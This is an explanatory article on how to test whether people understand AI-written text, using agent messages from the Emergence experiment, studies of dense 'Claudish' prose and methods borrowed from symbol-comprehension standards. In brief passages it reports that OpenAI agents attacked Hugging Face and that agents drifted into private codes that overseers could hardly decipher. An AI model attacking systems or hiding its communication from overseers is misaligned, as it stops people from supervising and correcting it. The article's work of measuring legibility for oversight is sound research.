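# Testing whether people understand AI output: open-ended interpretation and forced-choice recognition across reader groups

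## What a comprehension test measures and why AI output needs one

People read a lot of AI-written text to make decisions. A coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands with little supervision) reports what it changed. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents that work together send each other messages that a supervisor may later need to read. An operator is a person who reads an AI system's output to use, supervise or correct the system.

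The operator's work depends on comprehension, which is a reader's ability to recover what a passage says and what follows from it. Testers measure comprehension by what the reader can then correctly state, pick or do, not by whether the reader reports having understood. Legibility is how well a given group of readers can understand a given kind of output under stated conditions. The same status report may be legible to an engineer who has the code open but illegible to an auditor who has five minutes and no code. Testers therefore define reader groups, also called cohorts, in advance by traits likely to affect comprehension, such as expertise or first language.

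Comprehension tests take two basic forms. In an open-ended test, readers state the meaning of a passage in their own words and coders score the answers. In a forced-choice test, readers must pick the meaning from a fixed set of options, and the wrong options are called distractors. Some readers will guess correctly, so a forced-choice score means little until the tester compares it with chance level, the expected score from blind guessing. Chance level is one divided by the number of options, or 50% with two options and 25% with four.

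### Both tests on one message

An agent built on an Anthropic model wrote the sentence "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time" during an experiment at Emergence, a New York laboratory that had agents cooperate in simulated societies. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) traces the story to a report by Robert Booth in the Guardian on 15 September 2026. In the Czech public broadcaster's account of that report, ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí*, the researchers take the sentence to mean that three independent reviewers (the "cold hands") had checked a piece of research and that it had become more accurate as a result.

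The origin of this interpretation is not quite settled. Antena 3's *„Demuraj plus memorie orală egal un ventil”* credits it to experts the Guardian consulted and presents it as probable. Gândul's *Situație îngrijorătoare. Modelele AI conversează într-un dialect „suprarealist”, neînțeles de către oameni* is also tentative about whether "paper" means a document. This interpretation will serve as the reference reading against which coders score readers' answers.

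An open-ended test of this message might ask readers what the sentence means and what they would now know about the paper if they were responsible for it. A coder would look for the document, the three reviewers, their independence and the gain in accuracy. "Three outsiders checked the paper and it got more accurate each time" would earn full marks. "The paper went through three drafts and got better" includes the number and the improvement but omits the independent check, the part that would give an operator a reason to rely on the paper.

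A forced-choice version might offer these four meanings:

- Three independent reviewers checked the paper, and each check made it more accurate.
- Three agents gave up on the paper, and each admitted it more openly than the last.
- The paper absorbed three older drafts, and each merger removed some exaggeration.
- Three reviewers rejected the paper, each with blunter reasons than the one before.

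The first option is the reference reading and the other three are distractors, so chance level is 25%. In the open-ended version, readers have to infer "reviewers" from "cold hands" unaided, while the forced-choice version shows them that word.

The second open-ended question tests whether readers understand what follows from a passage, which is part of comprehension. An operator who reads the passage correctly knows that the paper has had outside checks and can weigh it accordingly. One who takes "more honest each time" as an admission that the early versions contained lies might withdraw a sound paper.

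### Spotting AI text, liking it and feeling sure of it

Telling AI text from human text is a separate skill from understanding it. On the blog slhck.info, a user of Anthropic's model Claude sorts "Claudish", a nickname for the English of Claude and other coding agents, into three levels. The lowest consists of stock phrases such as "Honest caveat: X" and "It's not X, it's Y". The blogger calls these phrases a dead giveaway, but they are also easy to follow. A reader's score at detecting such text would not measure whether they understood it.

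Whether readers like a text is also separate from whether they understand it. The same blogger detests those stock phrases as lazy, but doesn't complain that they are unclear. At the second level, the complaint is about compressed half-sentences that use nouns as adjectives, such as "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". At the third, the words are ordinary but the context is missing. When asked to correct a report, Claude wrote in a heading that a cause and a lever "Were Misstated", and a new reader had no way to know how the earlier version had described either. These examples come from one user and don't show how common the problem is, but they clearly separate annoyance from incomprehension. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, read transcripts from the Emergence experiment and, as SmarterArticles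 quotes him, found "an Irish surrealist quality to all this". A reader can also enjoy that quality without being able to say what any of the agents did.

Readers can sincerely believe they understood something they misread. Someone who takes "cold hands" to mean unwilling co-workers may feel no doubt and rate their own understanding as highly as someone who has it right. For an operator, this is worse than confusion, because a confused reader will probably ask what the phrase means, while a confident one will act on the wrong reading. Readers' own ratings are worth collecting alongside test scores to show how often readers are confident but wrong, but they cannot replace the test.

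### Why the question became pressing in 2026

AI output needs a comprehension test partly because many people now read dense AI prose every day at work. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes Claudish as compact technical vocabulary, such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", that coding agents use to make very concise statements about fairly complicated relationships. Many of these terms already existed in various technical fields. Deng points out that Claude draws on all of those fields at once, which one person might not be able to do, so even technical readers meet terms from outside their own field.

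Deng built a translator to help readers with this style and a dictionary of expressions he had noticed. The translator runs on ProgramAsWeights, his research group's project for compiling plain-language instructions into small neural functions that run locally. It has drawn over a million views on X, which is good evidence of interest but weak evidence about comprehension, since people may have viewed it for amusement. Deng also says that readers who get used to the style can follow an agent's compressed output immediately, and that he now catches himself calling things "byte-identical". If he is right, people who spend their days with coding agents find the same text easier to understand than other readers do, and a single score for all readers would hide that difference.

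Comprehension tests matter even more for messages between agents, because no human is the intended reader. ČT24 reports that the longer the Emergence agents communicated, the less people could follow them. It also reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, wrote some messages in plain English and others in strings of abbreviations and characters that a human could hardly decipher. SmarterArticles paraphrases Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, as saying of supervision that observability is not the same as understandability. An operator who has every message on file may still not know what the agents agreed to do.

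Some claims about whether people can understand AI output have been made without testing people. The Euronews headline *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) doesn't specify which humans were baffled, or how badly. *GlossoGen* (2026), a study of language that emerges among cooperating agents, makes a more careful claim but doesn't test it on people either. It gave agents a generous or a tight time budget for a task and measured their messages by perplexity, a score for how badly a language model predicts a text. The model was GPT-2, an old model trained on English, so high perplexity meant that the messages were unlike English. Agents with plenty of time had no need to depart from English, but under the tight budget some groups developed a systematic private code. *GlossoGen* argues that most humans would struggle to decode it without significant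 time and context. That is very plausible, but GPT-2's perplexity scores don't measure how well people understand the messages.

### Counting the features that slow readers

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to explain what makes AI prose hard. Its two hypotheses are that recent models overuse constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slow or effortful reading, and that training which rewards dense information pushes them to do so.

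The researchers first built a corpus from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families. Twelve models held 120 casual conversations on ten topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing the user. The nine larger models also looked for bugs in five public code repositories, in 45 sessions. All 14 wrote essays on seven school assignments, producing 980 essays. In the coding sessions, the researchers analysed only the last text an agent wrote before handing back to the user, so their results cover prose addressed to a person and exclude what the agents wrote between steps.

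Software then parsed every sentence and counted the features below, with a separate classifier judging the doubtful cases of the two that involve verbs.

| Feature | Example from the models' output | Why it may slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause | "one of the best genres you could pick" | The word order is unusual and the parts stand further apart |
| Long dependency | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | The reader holds "guitar" in memory until "teaches" arrives |
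| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must work out which noun modifies which |
| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | The word changes its part of speech |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The mismatch can force a second analysis of the sentence |
| Rare word sequences | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Unpredictable words take longer to read |

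Because a count means little on its own, Clark and colleagues used two baselines. The first was human text of a roughly similar kind. They compared the chats with film and television subtitles, the coding sessions with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the essays with 2,934 highly graded essays by American school students. They also used Wikipedia as a further comparison. The second baseline was a paraphrase, made by machine-translating each sentence into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but keeps the content roughly the same. If a feature becomes rarer after this translation, the model could have said the same thing without it.

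All nine larger models used more inanimate subjects with animate verbs and more rare word sequences than the human baseline. Most also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and, in conversation, more object relatives without "that". For inanimate subjects and rare sequences, the human baseline consists only of essays by students in grades 6 to 12. The researchers did not score the human chat and coding texts for inanimate subjects, and they used those same texts to define which sequences count as rare, so they could not also compare the models against them. A practised adult, like the models, might use more rare sequences than a twelve-year-old. However, nobody corrected the students' spelling, and misspelt words should raise their count of rare sequences, which makes the models' higher count more striking.

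The paraphrase comparison covers all three settings. Almost all the larger models had more rare sequences in their original text than in the round-trip translation, and the pattern largely held for verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and object relatives without "that". Object relatives that keep the "that" were less common in the original text, which fits a preference for dropping optional words. The effects were smaller in the essays, perhaps because long exchanges invite more compression than a single prompt. Machine translation may flatten any text towards common wording, in which case some of the gap would appear whoever wrote the original. Results from the small models partly address this concern, because the same procedure had little or no effect on the rare-sequence measures for the Llama models and the basic Olmo model.

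Differences between the models also suggest that training plays a part. In the Olmo family, the rare-sequence effects were larger in the version trained to follow instructions than in the base model, which has only learned to continue text. They were larger still in the version trained to reason, where they were as large as in the frontier models. Newer models did not always have harder phrasing, though. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. Harder phrasing did not mean shorter reports either. Opus 5 was the only model whose coding replies reached the session's length limit, which happened in three of its five sessions.

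### Training a model to be brief

To test the second hypothesis, Clark and colleagues took a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and trained it to turn structured descriptions of events into single English sentences. Most of the events allowed a shorter and a longer wording with the same meaning, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". The reward for a sentence *y* in answer to a prompt *x* was

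R(x, y) = c(x, y) · f(y) − λ|y|

where c is 1 for a correct sentence and 0 otherwise, f is 1 for the right format, |y| is the length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and λ sets the price of each token. Both wordings count as correct, so only the price separates them. A second setting, β, penalises the model for drifting away from its original habits. At the theoretical optimum, if the short wording saves Δ tokens, training adds λΔ/β to the logarithm of the odds in its favour. With β at 0.04 and one token saved, a price of 0.01 would move an even split only to about 56 to 44, while a price of 0.1 would move it to about 92 to 8.

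The trained models behaved much as the formula suggests. When β was above zero, the preference for short wordings rose gradually with the length penalty. When β was zero, any length penalty led to a nearly absolute preference, and the model dropped "that" over 98% of the time in both of the trained constructions where the word is optional. Human speakers vary the choice with context, and tend to keep "that" when the words after it are less predictable. The preference also spread to untrained phrases with an optional "that", such as "sure that" and "so that". Of four unrelated constructions, only one shifted ("the old house's roof" for "the roof of the old house"), and only when β was zero.

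Clark and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They used a toy task and a model far smaller than the ones whose output operators read. The result makes it credible that penalizing length could produce some of the clipped grammar in their corpus. It cannot establish that the frontier models acquired their style this way, because the researchers had no access to those models during training.

They also tested no readers. They measured how often a text contains features that slowed readers in earlier experiments on other texts, but people who read slowly may still understand. An engineer who knows that programmers call a failing test "red" may read "verified red against the original" without pausing, although the phrase counts as a rare sequence. Readers can also fail to understand a phrase that a feature count wouldn't flag. In the message about the paper, a count would presumably flag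 "a paper that ate" because it pairs an inanimate subject with a verb for living things. Rewording it as "a paper that went through three cold hands" would remove the flag, but a newcomer still wouldn't know that the hands are reviewers.

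## Choosing the passages and fixing the right reading

Before showing anyone the message about the paper, a tester has to decide what counts as understanding it. Understanding could mean being able to restate the message, draw an inference from it, predict what the agent will do next, or choose the right response. These are different abilities, and each needs its own question.

| Kind of understanding | Question about the "cold hands" message | Answer that earns the mark |
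|---|---|---|
| Restating | According to this message, what happened to the paper? | Three independent reviewers checked it, and it became more accurate each time. |
| Inference | Had anyone besides its authors read the paper before the agent wrote this? | Yes, the reviewers had. |
| Prediction | Will the agent now use the paper or send it out for another check? | Whichever the log shows the agent did next. |
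| Response | Other agents want to build on this paper today. Do you let them, stop them, or look at something first? | Look at the reviews first, and leave the paper in place meanwhile. |

The message doesn't determine the answer to the prediction question, so a reader may understand every word and still get it wrong. The question partly measures knowledge of the system, since someone who knows the agent's habits may get it right without understanding the sentence. The correct answer to the response question depends on the operator's instructions as well as the message. If three reviews are enough for approval, it is correct to let the other agents go ahead. Testers have to give readers those instructions, or they will mark people down for not knowing them.

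Whether to test restating or choosing a response should depend on the operator's job. Someone who passes status reports on to a manager mainly has to restate them accurately, while someone who can halt an agent has to choose responses. A restating question is still useful for the second operator, because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. For example, a reader who mistakenly thinks three colleagues caught the paper lying would also want to look at the reviews first.

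Breaking a passage into separate facts makes the questions easier to write. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) uses 56 small artificial worlds, each a program with fixed rules. Each world has a list of five to eight facts, 323 in all, such as the goal, the order of steps and the quantities needed. Each fact has a multiple-choice question, and the options include "the note does not say". That option is worth copying. For the message about the paper, a tester could ask who the reviewers were, and the right answer would be that the message doesn't say. A reader who names somebody has added information.

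### Where the reference reading comes from

A reference reading is most secure when the task fixes the meaning before anyone writes. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) uses games in which one model describes a target picture and another has to find it among up to ten. The experimenters know the target, so they can score a reader's choice even if the description contains an invented word such as "blorple".

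However, the task only fixes what the writer was supposed to convey, and the message may not convey it. When GPT-4o had to describe a computer-generated scene of geometric objects in one word of ordinary language, the receiver picked the right scene half the time, compared with 95% under a limit of 100 words. A person who fails on one of those one-word messages may have read it as well as anyone could. A correct choice doesn't prove that the reader understood the whole message either, since they may find the right flag from the word "red" without knowing what "blorple" adds. Most of what operators read also doesn't come from a task like this.

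For passages from ordinary traffic, testers can ask the model what it meant, but its explanation is new text, not a record of how it produced the original. In a fresh session without the log, the explanation can only be a guess from the wording, as any other reader's would be. In the original conversation the model has more context, but its explanation may still be more definite than the original meaning was. Testers can ask several times without suggesting an answer and discard explanations that disagree, though a model's explanations can also be consistently wrong.

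Explanations that agents give each other during the work are better evidence of what a message means. In some runs of *GlossoGen*, agents could agree on conventions in a separate channel between rounds, and agents who joined later sometimes asked what a term meant. A definition from that channel was written before the message it explains, and the partner had to use it.

Testers can also look at what the receiving agent did. In the *GlossoGen* task, one agent sees a fictional alien patient's symptoms, another has the list of treatments, and they have to get the right treatment applied by exchanging short messages. A language model checks each action against the correct treatment. The alien is a cube, and each treatment targets one of its six faces at one of three intensities, so a blind guess would get both right about once in 18 tries. If the receiver reliably gets both right, the messages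 very likely carried both pieces of information.

A wrong action is harder to interpret. An observer who reports the wrong symptom may receive the treatment for that symptom and carry it out as instructed, so the round fails even though the observer understood the instruction. *GlossoGen* also lets researchers edit a message and re-run the exchange from there. This is more informative than watching, because researchers can tell that a word mattered to the receiver if changing it changes what the receiver does.

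Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, apply a similar idea to reasoning text, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. They delete one earlier sentence, keep all the others, and have the model write a later sentence again. Formally, a step *s*<sub>t</sub> depends on an earlier step *s*<sub>c</sub> if and only if

M(q, all steps before *s*<sub>t</sub>) ≉ M(q, the same steps without *s*<sub>c</sub>)

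where M is the model's next sentence, q is the question it is working on and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The rule leaves out the sentence immediately before *s*<sub>t</sub>, because a model that loses its most recent sentence may simply write it again. Levy and colleagues used only cases where a second model judged the two versions clearly alike or clearly different, so their reference readings don't cover borderline cases.

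Deletion shows what the model relied on, which can be quite different from what the text says. In one example, a maths problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier sentence that gave the 60 metres did not, presumably because the model could still find the figure in the question. A reader who traces the 60 metres to that earlier sentence has understood the text but is wrong about the model. Deletion is therefore a good way to find which step the model depended on, but a poor way to establish what a passage says. It can also miss the model's reliance on a fact that appears twice, since removing either copy may change nothing. And a changed sentence may leave the final answer as it was, so a tester who cares about the answer has to let the model continue to the end.

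When none of this is available, testers can ask experts to read the log and independently write down what the passage means. Agreement between them is reassuring, but they may share a mistake. One of the Emergence agents wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Gândul and ČT24 explain demurrage as a charge on idle wealth, and Antena 3 as a fee on shipping containers that stay too long. Both meanings exist outside the experiment. A panel of shipping lawyers would probably agree unanimously on the container fee, but only the agents' own use of the word can show which meaning applies here.

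Readers can also differ from the writer without misunderstanding anything. In *What is the message?*, Schuster, Gregory and colleagues compared their own readings of some *Scientific American* charts with what the magazine's staff meant the charts to convey. The two only partly matched, and the differences were often in emphasis and framing. A reference reading should therefore separate the points an answer must contain from those it may contain, so that coders don't penalise readers for stressing something else.

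### How firm is the reading of "cold hands"?

Some parts of the accepted interpretation are firmer than others. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, which draws on Emergence's full report, states that the agents called independent reviewers "cold hands" but puts "presumably" before its account of the whole sentence. Baronchelli (2026), who studies how groups come to share words, gives the same meaning for "cold hands" in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. He describes one agent introducing an expression and others adopting it until they used it without explanation.

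He studies how groups come to share words, and he describes how one agent introduced an expression and others adopted it, eventually using it without explanation.

The rest of the sentence is less certain. Gândul mentions three reviewers, while The Insider mentions three checks, which one reviewer could have done alone. "More honest" could mean either that the paper became more accurate or that it became more open about its limits but kept its errors. The difference would affect how much an operator trusts the paper. The outlets' broad agreement doesn't settle which reading is right, because they all draw on the Guardian's article or Emergence's report.

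A tester could settle most of this from the log by finding the earliest uses of "cold hands", ideally one where an agent explains the phrase or names the reviewers. The tester would then check the paper's history for three reviews by different agents before the message, with corrections after each. If the later versions contain new caveats but no corrections, "more open about its limits" is the better reading.

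If the log contains no reviews, either the reading is wrong or the agent made a false claim. A reference reading describes what the agent claimed, so a reader who correctly reports a false claim has still understood the message.

On a platform that can replay the exchange, a tester could also replace "three cold hands" with "three independent reviewers" and see whether the other agents react the same way. The tester would also need a run with "no cold hands", because agents that ignore the message will react the same way to any wording. Until someone has run such tests, coders should accept "three checks" as well as "three reviewers", and "more candid" as well as "more accurate".

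### Drawing the sample

A random sample of messages gives the best estimate of how much everyday traffic readers understand, but it is bad at catching rare messages. Suppose that 1% of messages are orders to halt a job, and a tester draws 40 messages at random. Each draw has a 99% chance of producing something else, so the chance of missing halt orders altogether is

0.99<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.67

A test of 40 messages will contain no halt order about two times in three. The tester would need 299 messages for a 95% chance of including at least one, and one example is not much to judge by. These figures assume that each message is drawn independently. If halt orders come in bursts and the tester takes all 40 messages from four conversations, the chance of missing them is even higher.

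Another approach is to list recurring expressions and test the most frequent. The Insider reports that the phrase "ledger remembers who" appeared almost 5,000 times among agents built on Mistral's models, used as a reminder that past actions affect how others judge an agent. An operator who doesn't know the phrase will often have trouble understanding the output. Frequent expressions also make it easier to fix a reference reading, because the tester can compare many uses. But operators probably learn these expressions first, so a test made only of them will overstate how well they understand the output as a whole.

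Testers can instead choose passages by how much harm a critical misreading could do, meaning a wrong interpretation that would lead the reader to a harmful action or omission. Baronchelli notes that words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" came to have practical force on the message board that OpenAI's agents used during the attack on Hugging Face. A text search will find those words, but it will miss a message like one Antena 3 quotes, in which an agent urges another to try a risky experiment because it is already "firstflagPOISONED" and has no points to lose. To find messages like that, a tester can start from consequential actions, such as deletions or permission changes, and collect what the agents wrote just before them.

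A mixed sample is usually sensible, provided the tester reports the results for each part separately. Suppose readers understand 90% of 30 ordinary messages and 20% of ten halt orders. The plain average over all 40 is 72.5%, which describes neither group. If halt orders make up 1% of traffic, weighting by traffic gives 89.3%, which looks fine even though readers misunderstand four out of five halt orders.

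Some passages will have no reference reading. Baronchelli says that some Emergence messages used technical jargon without a clear referent. According to The Insider, the study classed 40% of the Gemini agents' messages as unintelligible, 35% of the OpenAI agents' and 30% of the Claude agents'. Language models made those judgements after being told to decide whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning, so the figures don't measure how well people would understand the messages. Still, they suggest that a tester could have to discard many passages.

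Dropping passages that experts cannot agree on, without reporting it, makes the output look more legible than it is. If experts cannot agree on 12 of 40 passages and readers understand 90% of the remaining 28, the readers have shown that they understand about 25 of the original 40, or 63%. The tester should report how many passages had no agreed reading alongside the score.

### How much of the conversation to show

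Readers should see what the operator would see at work. If the operator receives single alerts, the test should show single alerts. If the operator can search the whole log but has five minutes, readers should get the log and five minutes. How much context readers get matters a good deal. In the study of magazine charts, about two-thirds of the researchers' own readings changed once they saw the accompanying text.

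Extra context can give away the meaning of a phrase. If the extract includes a message in which an agent explains "cold hands", the test mostly measures whether readers can find a definition. An operator may have to do that too, but the tester should score it separately from understanding the phrase unaided. A rule fixed in advance, such as "the ten messages before and none after", prevents the tester from choosing a helpful extract for one passage and a bare one for another. Leaving out later messages also keeps readers from learning how things turned out.

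The experts who fix the reference reading can use the whole log, so they may include facts that nobody could get from the extract. To catch this, someone who hasn't seen the log should try the questions using the extract alone. Where the extract doesn't settle a point, "cannot tell" is the right answer for an operator who sees nothing else.

### Adding a control text

If 55% of readers answer the inference question correctly, the problem may be the wording, the question or the subject. A control text helps separate these causes. One group reads the original, a comparable group reads a plain version, and both answer the same questions. If 95% of the second group answer correctly, the original wording lowers the share of correct answers by 40 percentage points. If only 60% do, rewriting the message would help very little. Each reader should see only one version of a given message, because the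 plain version reveals what the original means.

For the running example, the plain version could be "Three independent reviewers checked the paper, and it became more accurate each time." Readers asked to restate the passage could copy this sentence, so the comparison works better with questions about inferences and responses. A paraphrase can expose a bad question, but it can't expose a wrong reference reading because it contains the tester's interpretation. If that interpretation is wrong, readers of the plain version will still agree with the answer key and score high.

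Automatic rewriting doesn't solve this. Translating the text into Japanese and back, as Clark, Martin and Mahowald did, would probably leave "cold hands" intact, since ČT24, Gândul and The Insider all translated the phrase word for word.

Testers can also compare the AI's message with a human message that has the same content, to see whether the AI's is harder to understand than a colleague's. People who work together also write shorthand that outsiders can't follow. To make the comparison fair, the tester should give a human writer the same facts, audience and length limit. In a similar comparison using their models, Carmeli and colleagues limited the length of both special-purpose codes and ordinary-language descriptions.

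*GlossoGen* offers another possible control, because agents with a budget of 2,000 characters a round kept writing English while handling the same kinds of symptoms and treatments as the agents limited to 150, who wrote in code. A tester could match coded and English messages that call for the same treatment, but readers' scores would then reflect the difference in length as well as the code. To separate the two effects, the tester would need a third version in plain English, cut to the length of the coded message.

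## Running an open-ended interpretation test

Designers of safety symbols have long had to find out whether strangers understand a compressed message, and much of their method also works for agent messages. *Graphical symbols* (2007), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out the steps in detail. ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2014) has replaced it, but the aim is still to measure how well a symbol communicates its intended message.

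### Wording the questions

The main question in the 2007 standard is "What do you think this symbol means?" Respondents see the symbol next to a note about where they would find it, such as "at an airport", and write "Don't know" if they can't give it a meaning. For an agent's message, the tester can ask "What do you think this message means?" and show whatever context the operator would have. Asking "What did the reviewers do to the paper?" would give readers the word they have to work out, and even asking "How did the paper improve?" would give away that it improved.

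Later questions can give away the answers to earlier ones. For example, asking whether anyone besides the paper's authors had read it introduces the idea of outside readers. That question should therefore go on a later page, and the software should stop readers from going back to edit their earlier answers.

ISO also has respondents start with an example, a well-known symbol with its meaning already filled in. This shows them what an answer looks like, but an example agent message can also teach them vocabulary. SmarterArticles reports that agents in one of the Emergence worlds used "cold read" 1,472 times for a check by someone with no stake in the outcome. A reader who saw that phrase explained in the example would have most of what they need to understand "cold hands". One test passage can explain another in the same way. ISO varies the order of the symbols between respondents, which spreads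 this effect out but doesn't remove it, so passages that explain each other should go to different readers.

After asking what the output means, the tester asks what the reader would do next. For symbols that call for an action, ISO's wording is "What action would you take in response to this symbol?" Many messages call for no action, so "What, if anything, would you do next?" is safer. The answer can also clear up an ambiguous interpretation. For example, "The paper came clean three times" could be praise for its candour or an accusation of lying. If the reader's next step is "I'd withdraw it", the coder can tell it was an accusation.

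### Writing the scoring guide

Before the main test, the tester should collect pilot answers from people who won't take part in it. Even 20 or 30 answers will probably include interpretations nobody predicted, and they show where the scoring rules are unclear.

In *Crowdsourcing Participatory Evaluation of Medical Pictograms Using Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Yu, Willis and colleagues (2013) asked about 100 online participants to interpret 20 pharmacy pictograms. For "take in the morning", several people wrote something like "take upon waking up", which one coder called partly correct and the other called wrong. Many of the coders' disagreements were about whether to infer something the participant had only implied. A tester who sees such answers in a pilot can decide how to score them before the main test.

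The guide below is for the message about the paper. Its two essential points are that someone other than the authors checked the paper and that the paper became more accurate or more candid as a result. Coders give no credit for "three" alone, because readers can copy it from the message.

| Class | Rule | Sample answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Both essential points | "Outside reviewers went over it three times and it had fewer mistakes each time." "It's had independent checks, and each one made it admit more of its limits." |
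| Partly correct | One essential point, with the other missing or unclear | "They revised it three times and it's more accurate now." "Three people who didn't write it have read it." |
| Wrong | Neither point, but no harm would follow | "Three agents are sharing the work on a paper." |
| Critical misreading | An interpretation that would lead to a harmful action or omission | "The authors have confessed to making things up. I'd withdraw it." |
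| No answer | Blank, "don't know", or a remark that gives no meaning | "No idea, this is gibberish." |

Coders should check each answer for a critical misreading first. For example, the answer "Three outside reviewers rejected the paper" would otherwise earn partial credit because it mentions the independent check, but an operator who believed it might discard a sound paper.

The tester decides in advance which actions count as harmful, because similarity to the right answer is a poor guide to harm. Yu and colleagues separated "wrong" answers from "completely wrong" ones. For the pictogram "take 1 hour before meals", their example of a "wrong" answer was "take medicine with food", yet they called that misinterpretation critical too when they discussed the results. ISO separately counts answers that are the opposite of the intended meaning, because they are important for safety. That count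 would include a reader who takes "stop" to mean "go", but could miss one who takes it to mean "slow down".

Some readers will interpret the message correctly and still choose a harmful action, such as deleting the earlier drafts because the paper has now had three reviews. Coders should mark the interpretation correct and record the action separately, so that the score measures only whether readers understood the message.

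### Strict and lenient scoring

Suppose 100 readers take the test. The coders find 42 correct answers, 30 partly correct answers, 12 wrong answers and 8 critical misreadings, and 8 readers give no answer. A strict rule that counts only correct answers gives a score of 42%. Half credit for partly correct answers raises it to 57%, and full credit raises it to 72%. Leaving out the readers who gave no answer would raise the strict score to 46%.

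The gap between scoring rules can be just as large with real answers. In the pictogram study, 52.4% of interpretations were correct and 40.2% were partly correct. Yu and colleagues gave partly correct answers half credit and reported an average of 72.5%. Full credit would have raised the average to 92.6%.

Strictness also depends on what the guide requires for a correct answer. Brantley (2005), in *Oral and Written Symbol Comprehension Testing*, a master's thesis at North Carolina State University, counted an answer as correct only if it showed knowledge of both the hazard or instruction and how to behave in response. Participants knew they should say how they would respond but often left it out. A separate box for the action lets coders distinguish people who misunderstood a symbol from people who forgot to say what they would do.

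The tester should choose the scoring rule before seeing the answers and report it with the score, since a numerical pass mark means little without it. The tester should also report the number of critical misreadings, 8 here, because readers can't work it out from any of the totals above.

### Two coders and a measure of their agreement

Under ISO's 2007 procedure, one person in each country sorts the answers. That person must not have taken the test or submitted the symbol. Two independent coders are better, because their disagreements show where the guide is unclear. Neither should know which reader group an answer came from, or whether the reader saw the original message or a plain version. It also helps to shuffle the answers and code everyone's reply to one question before starting the next, so that a reader's good first answer doesn't influence how the coder judges the second.

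Even when the group label is hidden, grammar and spelling can reveal a reader's first language. Someone other than the scorer can correct the spelling beforehand without changing the wording, since rewording may also correct mistakes in the interpretation.

Suppose the coders sort 100 answers into right and wrong as follows.

| | Coder B: right | Coder B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: right** | 40 | 10 |
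| **Coder A: wrong** | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Some of that would happen by luck. Each coder marks half the answers right, so two coders who handed out marks at that rate without reading anything would both say "right" 25% of the time and both say "wrong" another 25%. The expected agreement is therefore 0.50. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders actually filled:

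κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Scoring student tests in reading comprehension* (2016), a set of procedures from Singapore, switched from percentage agreement to kappa between one project and the next.

Percent agreement can be high while kappa is low. Suppose two coders score 100 answers. Both mark 85 right and 5 wrong, and they disagree on the other 10, with each coder marking 5 of those right. They agree 90% of the time, but because each has marked 90% of the answers right, the agreement expected by chance is 82% and kappa is only 0.44. This often happens with easy passages, which produce too few wrong answers to show whether coders can spot them. It makes sense to report kappa with the table of counts.

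Kappa also does little to show whether one coder is harsher than the other. Suppose that in the first example Coder A had marked all 20 disputed answers right and Coder B all 20 wrong. Kappa would be 0.62, barely changed, but Coder A would report a score of 60% and Coder B 40%.

A high kappa also doesn't show that the coders are right. If 15 readers write that the paper went through three drafts and got more accurate, and both coders mistakenly give this full marks, kappa can be 1 while the strict score is 15 points too high. The tester can catch such errors by planting some answers whose class is already known. This checks whether the coders apply the guide properly, but it can't expose a wrong reference reading, because the tester used the same reading to classify the planted answers.

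With five classes, ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "correct" and "partly correct" the same as one between "correct" and "critical misreading". A weighted kappa counts the more serious disagreements more heavily, using weights the tester chooses beforehand. Yu and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and got 0.83 for their four classes.

### Settling disagreements

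The tester should calculate agreement before the coders discuss anything, then score disputed answers by a rule written in advance. In the first example, the score is 40% if disputed answers count as wrong, 50% if they earn half a mark, and 60% if they count as right.

Brantley had three judges score every answer and used the score that at least two of them gave. There was no answer on which all three gave different scores. Yu and colleagues calculated percentages for each of their two coders and averaged them. They also describe a Hong Kong study in which three judges had to be unanimous, and any answer they disagreed about earned half a mark. Averaging is simple and works for a group's score, but it doesn't settle what a particular reader understood. Adding a third coder does, with some extra work.

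If either coder flags a possible critical misreading, a third person who knows the operator's instructions should review it, even if the other coder thought the answer was only vague.

### Readers who understand but write poorly

A short written answer may leave out things the reader knows. Brantley tested two remedies, having people speak instead of write and asking them for more detail. Half of the 100 participants were psychology students, and the rest were older adults and volunteers from places such as flea markets. Each person interpreted the same 31 safety symbols using one of five methods, with 20 people per method.

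| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Written, no follow-up | 66.6% |
| Written, follow-up after all the symbols | 81.3% |
| Spoken, no follow-up | 56.6% |
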